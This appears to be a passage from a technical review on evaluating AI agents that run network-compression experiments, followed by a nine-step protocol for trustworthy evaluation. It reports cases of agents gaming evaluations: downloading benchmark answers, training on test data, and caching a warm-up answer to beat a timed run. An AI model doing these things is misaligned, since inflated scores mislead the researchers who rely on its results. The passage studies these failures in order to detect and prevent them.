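The gaps amount to 13% to 30% of the improvements, so most of what these agents found was real. The gaps also include runs that did better on the test data, so they reflect ordinary noise as well as selection bias. Errors of this size would matter more in compression. An error of 2.5 points leaves most of a 19-point accuracy improvement intact, but it could erase a pruning pipeline's 0.6-point lead over its rivals.

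### Agents that used test data

Several studies have documented agents that trained on test data or looked up the answers. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their system on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the solutions' code, they found problems with five of the 11. On one task, the agent had downloaded a public copy of the benchmark and looked up the answers, which gave it a perfect score of 1.0, compared with the best published result of 0.78. On another, it had trained on public data that contained the test examples. The other three solutions relied on pretrained models that had probably seen the benchmark or had learned a nearly identical task.

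Separate scoring didn't prevent any of this, because the data was freely available online. For five of the six clean results, the agent had trained models from scratch, without outside data.

Instructions don't prevent agents from training on test data either. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents get a language model and a limited time to improve it by further training. All of them showed that they knew training on test data was against the rules, but an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on one benchmark's evaluation data, which a popular hosting site labels "train". In the ten-hour runs, this happened with three of the four starting models. The agent apparently took the label at face value, so this may have been a mistake, but it inflates the scores either way.

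Agents can also exploit how a test works without seeing its data. Li and colleagues examined 252 solutions, the best of three runs for each of seven language models on 36 tasks. They classified 16 as exploiting the evaluation and only three as genuinely new methods. A language model assigned most of these labels, and people checked only the candidates for novelty, so the count of 16 is approximate. In one case, an agent asked to speed up a calculation saved the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed run. An agent that compresses networks for speed could do the same if the timing script reuses its warm-up inputs.

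It is usually hard to tell from a results table whether an agent trained the pruned network on the evaluation data. ImageNet's official validation images and labels are public, and a pruned network trained on them would look unusually accurate, but longer fine-tuning can have the same effect. A perfect score is a warning sign, as is a large gain that appears only on benchmarks with public answers. Testing both the pruned and unpruned networks on new images also helps, because a pruned network trained on the validation images should lose much more accuracy on new images than the unpruned network does.

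### A protocol for agent-run experiments

The following procedure is for a developer who wants to compare an agent with other ways of compressing the same network.

1. Keep the test data on a machine that the agent can't reach. Block internet access, or allow only a list of approved sites, and supply the starting weights yourself so that the agent can't substitute a better network. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on training coding agents, describes similar precautions, including the removal of old file versions that contain solutions. When the system blocks an action, it tells the agent so, and the agent can continue by legitimate means.

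2. Let a separate program do all the scoring. It should load the saved network, count the parameters and MACs, time it on inputs that the agent hasn't seen, and measure accuracy. The agent's own figures shouldn't appear in any results table.

3. Use a large development split and return as little information as the search needs. Five thousand items is a reasonable minimum for image classifiers. Feedback can be as simple as whether a candidate met the size limit and whether it beat the best one so far.

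4. Set a maximum number of scored submissions before the search, as *Scalpel and Brush* did, and log each one. A paper's own counts can disagree if nobody does this. Esmat and colleagues give an average of 3.2 revisions in one ablation, although their ResNet-50 search took 31. These figures may count different things, but readers need a single log.

5. Enforce time limits from outside. The agent's process should stop when the time is up, even in the middle of a training run, because a program that watches its own clock can overrun, as Orcetra did. In *AIRA2*, any single piece of code stops after nine hours, which prevents one stuck experiment from using up the whole search.

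6. Read the logs and the final code. Automatic rules can find downloads and attempts to open forbidden files, and a language model can flag suspicious steps for a person to check. *IQuest-Q1* removes confirmed cases of cheating from its training data. In an evaluation they should stay in the results as failed runs, since dropping them would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

7. Run the whole search several times and report every run, including crashes and networks that missed the size limit. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the gap between the strongest and weakest language models was 0.237 for the average of three runs but only 0.122 for the best of three. Reporting the best run would therefore have hidden about half of the difference. Within a run, between 11% and 27% of the attempts in *FML-bench* crashed, ran out of time or broke a rule of the task, and these use up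 the budget too.

8. Give the exact version of the language model, the version of the software that connects it to its tools, and the dates of the runs. Replacing Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 moved *AIRA2* from 71.8 to 81.5 on the leaderboard scale after 24 hours. Changing only the surrounding software raised the average score of another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, from 0.587 to 0.642.

9. Open the test data once, after the search has ended, and score the agent's network and all the baselines with the same program.

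Steps 1 and 2 matter most, because a mistake there can make the score meaningless, while a missing repeat or version number only makes it harder to interpret. They also need little computing time. The repeated searches in step 7 need the most.

If the logs leave doubts, the reproduction test by Bertran and colleagues is a further check. Someone condenses the agent's strategy into a short description, and a fresh agent follows it without access to the development data. In their stress test, which used descriptions of up to 128 tokens, the method flagged all 38 overfitted models and wrongly flagged six of the other 64. For a pruned network, the test would take one more round of pruning and fine-tuning. It can catch an agent that trained on the development images, but with a tolerance of 5% it would miss a score inflated by half a point.
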